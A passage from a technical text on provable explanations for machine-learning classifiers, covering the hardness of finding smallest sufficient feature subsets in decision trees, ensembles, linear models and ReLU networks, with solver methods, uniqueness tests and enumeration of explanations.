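Searching only the features on the path can also miss the smallest sufficient subset. Suppose the bank's tree tested savings before the guarantor whenever the applicant had a job. It could make the same decisions, but this applicant's path would test only {job, savings}, which is irreducible. A search within the path would return both features, even though the guarantor alone is sufficient.

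### Why the smallest subset is hard

Finding a smallest sufficient subset for a tree's prediction means finding a smallest hitting set, which is NP-hard in general. This doesn't prove that the problem is hard for trees, because the hitting-set instances that come from trees might be easy. Barceló and colleagues ruled this out by encoding another NP-complete problem in a tree.

Their starting point is a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. A group of points dominates the rest if every point outside the group has an arrow coming from a point inside it. It is NP-complete to decide whether some group of k points does this. Because there are no loops, one can number the points so that every arrow leads from a lower number to a higher one. The tree then has one yes/no feature per point:

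1. It tests the features from the highest number to the lowest. If they are all 1, the class is positive.
2. When it meets a feature i that is 0, it moves to a side branch, which tests the points that have arrows into i.
3. If any of those points is 1, the class is positive. If they are all 0, or there are none, it is negative.

The points with arrows into i have lower numbers than i, so the tree has not tested them yet, and no path tests a feature twice. The tree stays small because each arrow adds only one test.

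Take the input in which every feature is 1. To reach the negative leaf in the branch for i, an input must have 0 for i and for every point with an arrow into i, so the list for that leaf contains exactly these points. A subset hits this list if it contains i or a point with an arrow into i, so it hits all the lists exactly when it dominates the graph. A sufficient subset of k features therefore exists if and only if a dominating group of k points does. For example, with arrows from A to B and from A to C, the lists are {A}, {A, B} and {A, C}, and the smallest sufficient subset is {A}.

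Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, give a more direct construction, which shows that trees can produce any lists. Given a collection of sets, they build a tree with one positive leaf for each set, which an input reaches only if the features equal to 1 are exactly the members of that set. For the all-zero input, the lists are the original sets. The tree has at most 2 × (number of sets) × (number of features) + 1 nodes. The problem is no easier when every path must test the features in the same order, even though this is a severe restriction.

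Known results on approximating hitting sets therefore apply to trees as well. The greedy method repeatedly takes the feature that appears in the most lists not yet hit, and its answer is at most 1 + ln m times the smallest size, where m is the number of lists. For 500 opposing leaves this is a factor of about 7, which is a loose bound, but no polynomial-time method can do substantially better on every tree unless P = NP. On the loan tree, the greedy method finds the optimal answer by taking the guarantor, which is in both lists.

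### Exact solvers on single trees

Programs that solve NP-hard problems exactly are often fast in practice. The most developed are SAT solvers, which take a logical formula over yes/no variables and either find values that make it true or prove that none exist.

To put the tree problem in this form, let sᵢ be true if feature i is kept. Each list becomes a clause, which requires at least one of its features to be kept. For the loan applicant, the formula is

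(s_guarantor or s_savings) and (s_job or s_guarantor),

together with the condition that at most k of the variables are true. With k = 1 the solver finds {guarantor}. With k = 0 it proves that there is no solution, and that proof is what certifies the answer as smallest. An equivalent form is a 0–1 integer program like the one for classifiers that abstain, with one constraint per list.

A tree with a thousand leaves gives a formula of fewer than a thousand clauses before adding the limit on k, which is small for a modern solver. In *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) tested SAT encodings on trees for recognising handwritten digits, with hundreds to over a thousand leaves, and found that solvers could handle them. Their encodings also cover a looser definition of sufficiency that allows some completions to change the class. This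 version needs much more elaborate formulas because the solver has to count completions.

Writing a separate program for each kind of explanation is inconvenient, so researchers have begun to build query languages in which a user describes the explanation and a general engine finds it. One early language, FOIL, cannot define the smallest sufficient subset, even for decision trees, yet some of the questions it can express belong to complexity classes far above Σ₂ᵖ. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) prove both facts in *EXPLAINER* and propose a replacement that adds a way to compare two subsets by size and limits how deeply a query can nest "for all" and "there is".

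Any fixed query in EXPLAINER needs only a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, however large the tree. For example, to decide whether a given subset is a smallest sufficient one, one can check its sufficiency directly and then use a single call to check whether a smaller one exists. Computing an explanation instead takes a number of calls that grows polynomially. Finding a smallest subset takes few calls, because each call can halve the range of possible sizes. For an image of 784 pixels, ten calls are enough to find the smallest size, and the last successful call also supplies the subset.

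These bounds are on the number of calls, and any one call could still take exponential time. They also depend on having a polynomial-time sufficiency check, which exists for single trees and some kinds of logical circuit but not for random forests.

### When the smallest subset becomes tractable

Parameterized complexity studies which aspects of a problem make it hard. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a quantity k if some method solves it in time f(k) × nᶜ, where n is the input size, c is a constant and f can be any function. The running time may grow very quickly with k, but for small k it remains reasonable even on very large inputs.

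An obvious candidate for k is the size of the explanation, since short explanations are the useful ones. One can try every subset of k features, and for a tree each check is fast. But an image of 784 pixels has over two trillion subsets of five pixels, and the exponent in the running time grows with k. Ordyniak and colleagues show that finding an explanation of size k in a tree is W[2]-hard, which is strong evidence that no fixed-parameter method exists for this k.

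Finding the smallest sufficient subset is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of leaves of whichever class has fewer, even if the other class has thousands. Ordyniak and colleagues derive this from a general theorem about circuits, but for trees there is also a direct proof.

Suppose first that the opposing class has m leaves, and therefore m lists. A program can go through the features one at a time and record the fewest features needed to hit every list in each of the 2ᵐ combinations of lists. With ten opposing leaves there are 1,024 combinations, however many features there are.

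If the input's own class has few leaves instead, the program can try every group of those leaves that includes the input's own leaf, because a sufficient subset confines all completions to some such group. For each group, it finds the features that would have to stay fixed to keep every completion within the group, then checks whether those features are sufficient. With ten leaves, there are 512 groups to try.

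Rules are harder to explain than trees, although they look simpler. A decision set is an unordered collection of if-then rules for one class, with the other class as the default, and a decision list is a chain of "if ..., else if ..." rules. For both, even checking sufficiency is hard, so finding an irreducible subset is hard too. This is because rules can overlap and jointly cover cases that no single rule covers. Trees avoid this difficulty because every input reaches exactly one leaf. Consider a decision set that accepts an input if x₁ is 1, if x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, or if x₂ is 0. These rules accept everything, so the empty set is sufficient, but seeing this requires combining all three. Deciding whether a collection of rules covers every input is coNP-complete even if each rule has at most three conditions, and Ordyniak and colleagues reduce this problem to checking whether the empty set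 is sufficient.

Finding the smallest subset for decision sets and decision lists is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of rules, which plays the same role as the number of leaves in trees. Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider (2026), in *Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models*, replaced the circuit theorem with a direct algorithm that is considerably faster and also works when an explanation needs to hold only for most completions.

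These results are useful for rule lists that people write or read, which are usually short. They don't help with a tree that has a thousand leaves split evenly between two classes, where the SAT solver remains the practical choice.

### Random forests and boosted trees

Single trees are rarely the most accurate model. A random forest trains many trees on random variations of the data and takes a majority vote, while boosted trees add up a score from each tree. In both kinds of ensemble, even checking whether a feature subset is sufficient becomes hard.

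For a linear classifier, the worst cases of the separate features add up. The trees of an ensemble can share features, so their worst cases may require different values of the same feature. Suppose that tree A votes no only when x₁ is 0, tree B votes no only when x₁ is 1, and tree C always votes yes. No input gets a no from both A and B, so the majority vote is always yes and the empty set is sufficient, even though adding up the trees' worst cases would give a majority for no.

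Adding up each tree's worst reachable leaf still gives a safe bound. If the total favors the predicted class, the subset is sufficient; otherwise, the test is inconclusive. In the example, this quick test would accept {1} and reject the empty set, so an algorithm that relied on it could return a subset with an unnecessary feature.

An exact check has to consider the trees together. One way is to merge them into a single tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then doing the same with each remaining tree. Each final leaf takes the majority vote of the leaves along its path. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a merged tree with up to a million leaves, which is manageable. A hundred trees with eight leaves each give up to 8¹⁰⁰ leaves, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

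For any fixed number of trees, merging them gives a single tree of polynomial size, so Ordyniak and colleagues can find an irreducible subset in polynomial time. The number of trees appears in the exponent of the running time, and they give strong evidence that this is unavoidable. Finding a smallest subset is NP-hard even for one tree.

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that ensembles remain hard to explain even when every tree has a constant size, because a forest of small trees can imitate a decision set. Given t rules, one can build a small tree per rule that votes yes if the input meets the rule's conditions, and add t − 1 trees that always vote yes. The forest has 2t − 1 trees, so a majority is t votes, and one matching rule is enough to reach it. With three conditions per rule, no tree needs more than four leaves. Checking whether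 the empty set is sufficient then means deciding whether the rules cover every input, which is coNP-complete. Ordyniak and colleagues show the same hardness for majority votes of trees with only two tests.

Bassan and colleagues compare ensembles with the single models inside them.

| Task | One tree | Ensemble of trees | One linear model | Ensemble of linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency check | polynomial | coNP-complete | polynomial | coNP-complete |
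| Smallest change that reverses the decision | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient subset | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Proving the Σ₂ᵖ result required repairing a gap in an earlier proof. Going from one model to an ensemble raises the complexity more for linear models than for trees, from sorting to Σ₂ᵖ. The problem also becomes hard with fewer models, since an ensemble of only two linear models is already hard. Suppose the first model votes yes when a weighted sum of the features is at least T, and the second votes yes when the same sum is at most T. If a positive decision needs both votes, the class is positive only when the sum is exactly T. Checking whether the empty set is sufficient for a negative input then means solving subset-sum, the problem that also makes abstentions hard to explain.

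In the worst case, pruning the trees in an ensemble does little to make provable explanations easier to compute, while reducing the number of trees helps a great deal. But a solver may easily handle a real forest of small trees, and merging trees could produce one with a million leaves, which would be too large to read.

### Exact solvers on ensembles

For a random forest, a SAT solver usually checks whether a feature subset is sufficient. The formula has variables for the feature values and for the leaf that the input reaches in each tree. It fixes the features in the subset at their original values and requires that enough trees vote for another class to change the forest's prediction. The subset is sufficient if the formula has no solution. The deletion algorithm makes one solver call per feature.

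The votes in boosted trees have different weights, so it is more natural to look for the completion with the worst total score. This is a MaxSAT problem, in which the solver must satisfy every compulsory clause while maximizing the total weight of the other clauses it satisfies. The compulsory clauses encode the structure of the trees, and the weights encode the leaf scores. The subset is sufficient if even the worst completion keeps the class. The boosted-tree comparison with Anchors showed that exact checks with constraint solvers can be quick enough for everyday use, but the explanations in that comparison were guaranteed to be irreducible but not to be the smallest.

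A smallest subset is harder to get because an ensemble can have exponentially many lists, one for each combination of leaves that changes the result. No program can write them all down in advance. It can, however, generate them as it needs them:

1. Find a smallest set that hits all the lists found so far. At the start there are none, so this is the empty set.
2. Check whether that set is sufficient. If it is, stop.
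3. If it isn't, the solver supplies a completion with another class. The features on which this completion differs from the input form a new list. Add it and return to step 1.

On the loan tree, the empty set fails because an applicant with no job and no guarantor is refused, which gives the list {job, guarantor}. If the program next tries {job}, that fails because an employed applicant with no guarantor or savings is refused, which gives the list {guarantor, savings}. The smallest set containing a feature from each list is {guarantor}, which passes the check. No sufficient subset can be smaller, because every sufficient subset must contain a feature from each list.

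The loop may run for an exponential number of rounds on a large ensemble, but it still gives a useful bound if the user stops it early. The current hitting set is never larger than the smallest sufficient subset, so its size is a lower bound, and the deletion algorithm gives an upper bound. If the hitting set has ten features when time runs out and the deletion algorithm has found a sufficient subset of twelve, that subset is at most two features larger than the smallest one.

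## When there is only one answer

Proving that a sufficient subset is the smallest possible establishes the minimum size but does not rule out other sufficient subsets of that size. The strongest form of uniqueness is having only one irreducible subset. Every sufficient subset then contains it, so any correct explanation of the decision must include its features. For a general model, this property is also easier to test than whether the smallest sufficient subset is the only one of its size.

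### A test for a single irreducible subset

A feature is necessary if the other features together are not sufficient, meaning that changing that feature alone can change the decision. The instance has exactly one irreducible subset if and only if its necessary features are together sufficient.

To prove this, we first show that every sufficient subset contains every necessary feature. If a sufficient subset lacked a necessary feature i, then by monotonicity the set of all features except i would also be sufficient, which contradicts the definition of a necessary feature. So if the set N of necessary features is itself sufficient, no irreducible subset can contain anything more, and N is the only irreducible subset.

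If instead N is not sufficient, any irreducible subset S contains N and at least one other feature, j. Because j is not necessary, the set of all features except j is sufficient, and the deletion algorithm can shrink it to an irreducible subset without j. This subset differs from S, so there are at least two irreducible subsets.

*On the Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) gives an example about college admissions. A college admits anyone who passed the entrance exam and also has good grades, work experience or an earlier application. Susan passed the exam and has good grades, but no work experience and no earlier application. Changing either her exam result or her grades would reverse the decision, and the two together guarantee it, so they form her only irreducible subset. Greg passed the exam, has work experience and has applied before, but his grades are poor. Only the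 exam is necessary for his admission, and it is not sufficient alone, so he must have more than one irreducible subset. He has two: the exam with work experience, and the exam with the earlier application. Darwiche and Hirth reserve the word "because" for cases like Susan's.

The test takes one sufficiency check per feature and one more for N. With yes/no features, each per-feature check takes a single run of the model because the feature has only one other value, as Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) point out in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*. Only the check on N can be hard. If it succeeds, N is also provably a smallest subset. So when an input has a single irreducible subset, finding the smallest subset takes only one hard check even for a neural network, although the general problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

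The proof uses only monotonicity, so the test still works when constraints rule out some inputs. It fails for baseline-sufficient subsets, for the same reason the deletion algorithm does. On the three-feature classifier with a baseline of zero, it would give {1, 3} as the only answer, although {1} and {3} are each sufficient on their own.

Even when an input has a unique explanation, other inputs can get the same decision without sharing all of those feature values. Take the earlier function that is 1 exactly when x₃ = 1 and x₁ = x₂. For the input (1, 1, 1), all three features are necessary, so the full set is the only sufficient subset, yet (0, 0, 1) gets the same class. Darwiche and Hirth prove that if an input changes so that it no longer has a necessary feature value but still gets the same decision, the decisions before and after the change have no irreducible subset in common.

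### A wider margin can bring more rivals

For an additive score and a positive instance, a feature is necessary when its worst-case loss is at least the margin. The irreducible subset is unique exactly when the worst-case losses of the features that are not necessary total less than the margin.

In the radio-station example, the margin is 2.56 and the losses for stations 1 to 4 are 6.43, 5.90, 0.00 and 2.49. Stations 1 and 2 are necessary because each one's loss exceeds the margin. The other two losses total 2.49, which is less than the margin, so {1, 2} is sufficient and is the only irreducible subset.

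Now suppose that about 81% of listeners are young instead of 10%, and nothing else changes. The constant rises from −2.19 to 1.45, and the margin rises to 6.20. Station 2 is no longer necessary, because its loss of 5.90 now fits within the margin. One can free stations 3 and 4, for a loss of 2.49, or stations 2 and 3, for a loss of 5.90, but not all three. So {1, 2} and {1, 4} are both smallest subsets, and the explanation is no longer unique, although the model's confidence in "young" has risen from 93% to 99.8%.

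The table shows what happens at every margin, with the losses held fixed.

| Margin | Irreducible subsets | Number of smallest subsets |
|---|---|---|
| up to 2.49 | {1, 2, 4} | 1 |
| 2.49 to 5.90 | {1, 2} | 1 |
| 5.90 to 6.43 | {1, 2}, {1, 4} | 2 |
| 6.43 to 8.39 | {1, 2}, {1, 4}, {2, 4} | 3 |
| 8.39 to 8.92 | {1}, {2, 4} | 1 |
| 8.92 to 12.33 | {1}, {2} | 2 |
| 12.33 to 14.82 | {1}, {2}, {4} | 3 |
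| above 14.82 | the empty set | 1 |

Widening the margin never makes the shortest explanation longer, but it can add ways to choose which features to free. The number of competing subsets rises and falls as the margin widens. For margins between 8.39 and 8.92, {1} is the only smallest subset, but the test for a single irreducible subset fails because {2, 4} is also irreducible.

For additive scores, checking whether the smallest sufficient subset is unique takes one more sum after sorting. The check swaps the freed feature that can reduce the score most for the kept one that can reduce it least. If the new total reduction is still below the margin, another subset of the same size is also sufficient. Otherwise the subset is unique, because every other choice of that many features to free gives a total at least as large. At a margin of 8.5, sorting frees stations 3, 4 and 2, and swapping station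 2 for station 1 raises the total to 8.92, so {1} is the only smallest sufficient subset.

For trees and other models that need a solver, the program can find a smallest subset, add a clause that forbids it, and search again for another of the same size. If the solver proves that no other exists, the smallest subset is unique.

### How many there can be

Suppose a classifier returns 1 when at least half of its n yes/no features are 1, and the instance has every feature equal to 1. Any half of the features is sufficient and no smaller subset is, so every half is a smallest sufficient subset. With 20 features there are 184,756 of them, and with 30 there are about 155 million. Bassan and colleagues use this majority vote to prove that the number can grow in proportion to 2ⁿ/√n. No model can have more, because no irreducible subset contains another, and Sperner's theorem of 1928 shows that a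 collection with this property can't be larger. Finding one of the smallest subsets is trivial here because the majority vote is a linear classifier.

Small decision trees can have the same problem. Suppose a tree with 40 tests goes through 20 pairs of binary features, (x₁, y₁) to (x₂₀, y₂₀), in order. At each pair it tests xᵢ and, if that is 1, moves on to the next pair. If xᵢ is 0, it tests yᵢ, refusing if that is 0 too and approving otherwise. It approves if it gets past the last pair. For the input with every feature equal to 1, a smallest sufficient subset has exactly one feature from each pair, so there are 2²⁰ of them, or more than a million.

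In practice, too, predictions often have more than one irreducible subset. On the 94,174 naive Bayes predictions in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, the program counted an average of 29,207.5 irreducible subsets per prediction, stopping at a million for any one prediction. Some predictions had just one. The true average is higher because of the cap, but it is a poor guide to a typical prediction because a small share of predictions with very large counts dominates it. At most 3% of the predictions can have reached the cap, or the measured average would have been larger.

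For decision trees, Audemard and colleagues counted the irreducible subsets exactly. One image of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664 of them, including some that differed on many pixels. The table gives the median over inputs for five of their datasets.

| Dataset | Irreducible subsets | Smallest subsets | Necessary features | Features in a smallest subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas (reoffending) | 16 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
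| Recidivism | 10,387 | 2 | 6 | 13 |
| Spambase (spam email) | 15,712 | 4 | 9 | 15 |
| MNIST, 3 vs 8 | 14,849,376 | 32 | 8 | 19 |
| Lending loans | 459 trillion | 3 | 8 | 16 |

Requiring the smallest size rules out nearly all the alternative subsets, but a few usually remain. In the paper's table of twelve of its larger datasets, every reported median number of smallest subsets is at least two. On the datasets with a reported median, the smallest subset was therefore unique for at most about half of the inputs.

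### Listing them all

Any program needs a long time to list billions of subsets, but it can avoid long waits between them. An algorithm has polynomial delay if the time between one answer and the next, and between the last answer and reporting that none remain, is polynomial in the size of the input. Marques-Silva and colleagues give such an algorithm for additive scores.

The program starts by computing a target, the total of all the losses minus the margin. A subset is sufficient when the losses of the features it keeps add up to more than the target. The program goes through the features from the largest loss to the smallest, keeps each one until the total passes the target, and reports the result. Then it backs up, frees the last feature it kept, and continues down the list. Before entering a branch, it adds up the losses still available and skips the branch if they can't bring the total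 above the target, so it never explores a branch that contains no answer.

With the margin of 6.20, the target is 14.82 − 6.20 = 8.62. The program keeps station 1, for a total of 6.43, then station 2, for a total of 12.33, and reports {1, 2}. It then frees station 2, finds that stations 1, 4 and 3 could still reach 8.92, keeps station 4, and reports {1, 4}. With station 4 also free, the total can't exceed 6.43, and with station 1 free, it can't exceed 8.39. Both are below the target, so the list is complete.

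Every subset the program reports is irreducible. The last feature added has the smallest loss in the subset, and the total had not passed the target without it, so removing any other feature would also leave the total too low. The program also finds every irreducible subset, because when the features of such a subset are added from largest loss to smallest, the total passes the target only at the last one. In the experiments, listing a million subsets for one prediction never took more than 12 seconds.

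For trees, Audemard and colleagues count the irreducible subsets without listing them. They build a logical formula whose solutions match these subsets one to one, then run a program that counts the solutions. The median time was at most a second on 87 of their 90 datasets. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (Takemura, Otani and Inoue, 2026) uses a form of logic programming that can list all the explanations of a single tree or an ensemble and encode a user's preferences among them.

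### Does one answer among many mislead?

Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, argue that a single explanation isn't enough when there are others. In their example, a lender approves anyone over 20 who wants the loan for education, anyone with a credit score above 700, and anyone with more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all these conditions has three irreducible subsets: age with purpose, credit score, and bank balance. An applicant told only about age and purpose cannot know that the credit score would have been enough by itself.

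The choice of subset matters more when some features are legally protected. Darwiche and Hirth describe a college that admits applicants with good grades who also passed the exam, are male, or come from a rich town. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich town, so her irreducible subsets are {grades, exam} and {grades, town}. The college would have admitted her whatever her town, but someone who sees only {grades, town} could easily think that her town decided it. The subset {grades, exam} gives a fair account of Lisa's case but leaves out the evidence that the classifier favours rich towns in other cases.

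Darwiche and Hirth prove that a decision depends on protected features exactly when every one of its irreducible subsets contains at least one, so finding a single subset without any shows that the decision doesn't depend on them. They also prove that a classifier is biased exactly when some irreducible subset of some decision contains a protected feature, so one explanation without protected features can't show that the classifier is unbiased.

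The defence is that each subset is still a true guarantee, and *On Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2022) stresses that a user can therefore safely reason from any one of them. An applicant who hears that age and purpose were enough has heard something true, but is justified in inferring something from the absence of the credit score only when there is one irreducible subset. The uniqueness test can establish this with n + 1 sufficiency checks, so a lender that runs it can tell the applicant whether other explanations exist.

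### Choosing by preference

One response to many answers is to let the user's preferences decide. *On Preferred Abductive Explanations* does this for random forests, using subsets that guarantee the class in more than half of the trees, taken one tree at a time. Such a subset is always sufficient and takes polynomial time to find, though it may contain a feature that the forest as a whole doesn't need. A user can state preferences in four ways:

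- a list of the features that may appear in an explanation, which can exclude technical terms or things the person cannot change;
- a rule that every explanation must satisfy;
- a ranking of the features, so that explanations avoid the least welcome ones first;
- a numerical weight for each feature, with the lowest total winning.

The problem is NP-hard only when weights are added, and a MaxSAT solver then finds the best subset. On the heart disease data, each input had an average of 41.7 smallest subsets of this kind, and weights cut the number of preferred ones to 1.3 or 1.4. On Compas the average fell from 6.0 to between 1.9 and 2.7. These averages cover only the inputs for which the solver listed every answer within a minute. The weights came from feature-importance scores and from how common the words in the feature names are. No users took part, so the experiment shows that weights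 reduce ties but not that people prefer the remaining subsets.

Ties are easy to remove. If the feature weights give no two subsets the same total, the best subset is unique for every model. But that uniqueness comes from the weights, and someone who chooses other weights can get a different answer. Preferences can also hide other explanations. If the college prefers explanations without protected features, Lisa will always receive {grades, exam}, even if a subset that includes a protected feature is also sufficient.

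Other criteria are based on which inputs an explanation covers, an approach Cooper and Amgoud take when constraints link the features. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (2025) uses solvers and hitting sets to compute the most general explanations for forests and boosted trees. In *On the Computation of Example-Based Abductive Explanations for Random Forests*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues require an explanation to cover enough of the reference cases the user supplies. They prove that this requirement raises the problem's complexity to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy (Σ₂ᵖ).

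### Summaries of all the answers

The set of necessary features is a natural summary, since its members belong to every explanation, the set is unique, and the uniqueness test already computes it. For decision trees, computing it takes polynomial time. But the set may be empty, as it is for the majority vote, and it can omit most of the features that appear in some explanation. For one digit image in Audemard and colleagues' tests, 94 pixels appeared in at least one of the 19,115,685 irreducible subsets, but only 6 appeared in all of them.

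Counting how often each feature appears in the irreducible subsets uses more of the information. Biradar and colleagues study three scores. The Holler–Packel index is the number of irreducible subsets that contain the feature. The Deegan–Packel index adds up 1 divided by the size of each of those subsets, so shorter explanations count more. The responsibility index is 1 divided by the size of the shortest irreducible subset containing the feature. In the lending example, the Holler–Packel index gives all four features a score of 1, while the other two give credit score and bank balance 1 each, and age and purpose ½ each.

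The three measures can disagree sharply. Suppose a rule with eleven yes/no features returns 1 if feature 1 is 1 or if at least two of the other ten are. When all eleven are 1, the irreducible subsets are {1} and the 45 pairs of the other features. Feature 1 appears in one subset and each other feature appears in nine, so the Holler–Packel index ranks feature 1 last, although it is the only feature sufficient by itself. The Deegan–Packel index also ranks it last, giving it 1 and the others 4.5. Responsibility ranks it first, giving it 1 and the others ½.

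Biradar and colleagues prove that each index is the only score that satisfies its own list of axioms, but the lists differ, so choosing the axioms amounts to choosing the index. Marques-Silva and colleagues found more than 2,000 predictions for which the rule from Anchors contained none of the most frequent features, and took this as a sign that the rule was less trustworthy. But that check would also cast doubt on {1}, which contains none of the most frequent features in this example and is the shortest explanation.

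### Objects that are unique by construction

Darwiche and Hirth define the complete reason for a decision as all its irreducible subsets joined by "or". This condition is unique up to logical equivalence. For the earlier loan applicant with a steady job, a guarantor and savings, it is "a guarantor, or both a job and savings".

For a decision tree or a suitable logical circuit, one can compute the complete reason without first finding the subsets. Each test offers two options, such as "a job, and the yes-branch approves" and "no job, and the no-branch approves". The method adds a third, "both branches approve", and deletes every option that requires a value the applicant doesn't have. In the loan tree, the yes-branch becomes "guarantor or savings" and the no-branch becomes "guarantor". The whole tree becomes "(job and (guarantor or savings)) or ((guarantor or savings) and guarantor)", which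 simplifies to the condition above. The computation takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, no matter how many irreducible subsets there are.

*On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) also expresses the complete reason as a list of requirements. For the applicant, these are "a guarantor or a job" and "a guarantor or savings", the same two lists from the tree that are used to find hitting sets. If an input violates one of them, the decision either changes or has a different explanation.

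The complete reason can be hard to read. For the digit image with 482 billion irreducible subsets, it would have 482 billion alternatives if written out, and the circuit that represents it compactly is no easier for a person to read. The naive Bayes experiments also showed that many classifiers are too large to translate into such a circuit.

Bassan and colleagues get a unique answer by explaining the whole model instead of one decision. A global sufficient subset is a set of features that is sufficient for every input, so the other features never affect the class. The paper proves that every classifier with yes/no features has exactly one irreducible global subset. Suppose S and T are both globally sufficient. Any change to features outside their overlap can be made in two steps, first to those outside S and then to those in S but not in T. Neither step can change the class, so the overlap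 is globally sufficient too. If S and T were different and both irreducible, the overlap would be smaller than at least one of them, which contradicts irreducibility.

The same argument works for numerical features, as long as the input reached after the first of the two steps is possible. Otherwise, there can be more than one answer. For example, if two features always have the same value and the model uses only the first, then {1} and {2} are both irreducible and globally sufficient.

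The unique global subset consists of the features that are necessary for at least one input. For the three-feature classifier and the loan tree, it includes every feature, and trained models rarely ignore many features. So the global subset can show that a model never uses someone's postcode, but it can't explain why the model refused a particular loan.

Finding the unique minimal subset for all inputs takes polynomial time for decision trees with yes/no features, although finding a smallest subset for one input is NP-hard. For neural networks, finding the unique subset takes one verifier call per feature. For linear classifiers, the problem is coNP-complete, although finding a smallest subset for one input needs only sorting. Bassan and colleagues show that the linear case is hard using whole-number weights, one extra feature of weight ½, and a bias of −(T + ¼). The extra feature can change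 a decision only if some of the other weights add up to exactly T, so deciding whether it matters means solving subset-sum.

Systems that run indefinitely show a similar trade-off. *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, 2026) explains behaviour such as "user 1 keeps getting access for ever" by sets of events, each an input at a particular time. Suppose user 1 requests access at every step and the system grants every request. Any infinite set of those requests is sufficient, but one can always remove another request from it, so no irreducible set exists. In other cases there are infinitely many irreducible sets. If the explanation may instead be a property of the whole sequence of inputs, there is always exactly one most general answer, here "user 1 makes requests infinitely often". It is the set of all input sequences that produce the behaviour,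 so it is the same for every run in which the behaviour occurs.

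## Why exact guarantees are rare for deep networks

Sufficiency is quick to check for a linear classifier, which has separate terms to add up, and for a single decision tree, which has a list of leaves to go through. A neural network usually has neither. It passes the input through layers of units called neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. In most research on provable explanations, that function is ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which turns negative numbers into zero. For ReLU networks, exact guarantees exist only for small ones, and nearly all of these guarantees concern irreducible subsets rather than smallest ones.

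### Two layers of difficulty

Suppose each feature is either 1 (yes) or 0 (no). ReLU(1 − x) is 1 when x is 0 and 0 when x is 1, so a single neuron can compute "not". ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so another can compute "and". These two operations are enough to build any logical formula, so a ReLU network can compute any formula with roughly one neuron per operation.

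Barceló and colleagues use this construction in their hardness proofs. For an input that makes the formula true, the empty set of features is sufficient for the network's answer exactly when the formula is true for every input, and deciding that is coNP-complete. Checking whether even one subset of a network's features is sufficient is therefore coNP-hard.

Finding a smallest sufficient subset is harder because there are exponentially many candidates, and each needs a check of this kind. Bassan and colleagues give this as the intuition for why the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The formal proof starts from a known Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, in which one is given variable settings that force a formula to be true and has to find the fewest of them that still do.

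Checking whether a subset is sufficient and searching for a smallest sufficient subset are separate obstacles. If every check were instant, finding an irreducible subset would be easy, but finding a smallest one would still be intractable in general.

Making the network shallower does not help much in theory, because Barceló and colleagues' hardness results already hold for networks with a small, fixed number of layers. They did find that depth matters for a related problem, finding the smallest change that reverses a decision. If the precision of the weights is limited and a standard kind of assumption from parameterized complexity holds, that problem is strictly harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks of 6.

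### Why sorting fails

For a linear classifier, each feature has one worst-case loss, whatever happens to the others, so sorting the losses gives a smallest subset. In a network, a feature's loss can depend on which other features are free. A small example has four features between 0 and 1 and the score

1 − 0.1(x₂ + x₃ + x₄) − 2[ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ + x₃ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ + x₄ − 1)].

The class is positive when the score is above 0, and the instance (0, 0, 0, 0) scores 1. Varying only feature 1 doesn't change the score, because ReLU(x₁ − 1) is zero for every allowed value. Varying only feature 2, 3 or 4 lowers the score by at most 0.1. These losses add up to 0.3, which is less than the margin of 1, so the method for linear classifiers would classify the empty set as sufficient. But the input (1, 1, 1, 1) scores −5.3, so the empty set is not sufficient.

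Using a true sufficiency check instead of the sum prevents this mistake but doesn't fix the order. The deletion algorithm, trying the smallest loss first, frees feature 1 and then can't free any of the others, since features 1 and 2 together can lower the score by 2.1. It returns {2, 3, 4}, which is irreducible, but {1} is also sufficient because the other three features together can lower the score by only 0.3. Freeing feature 1 causes no loss if the others are fixed and a loss of 6 if they are free, so whether it belongs first or last in the order depends on which subset one wants.

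The same example explains why a program cannot test features separately and free all those that pass. Every one of the four passes alone.

### One query per feature

The deletion algorithm only requires a way to check sufficiency, so it works unchanged for neural networks. A verifier can do this check. It is a program that either proves a property of a network for all inputs in a region or finds an input that violates it. Ignatiev and colleagues were the first to do this for neural networks, using a general solver for mixed integer linear programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers.

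The program encodes each neuron with a variable z that is 0 or 1. It writes the neuron's weighted sum plus constant, t, as y − s, where y is the neuron's output and neither y nor s can be negative. When z is 1, y must be 0, so the neuron is off. When z is 0, s must be 0, so the neuron is on and y equals t. The solver then searches for values of the features outside the subset that give some other class at least as high a score.

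Once every neuron in a ReLU network is fixed as on or off, the whole network is linear, and checking whether a feature subset is sufficient becomes a linear program. But the number of on/off combinations doubles with each neuron, so twenty neurons have about a million. Solvers can usually discard most combinations without trying them, but in the worst case the number they must try still grows exponentially.

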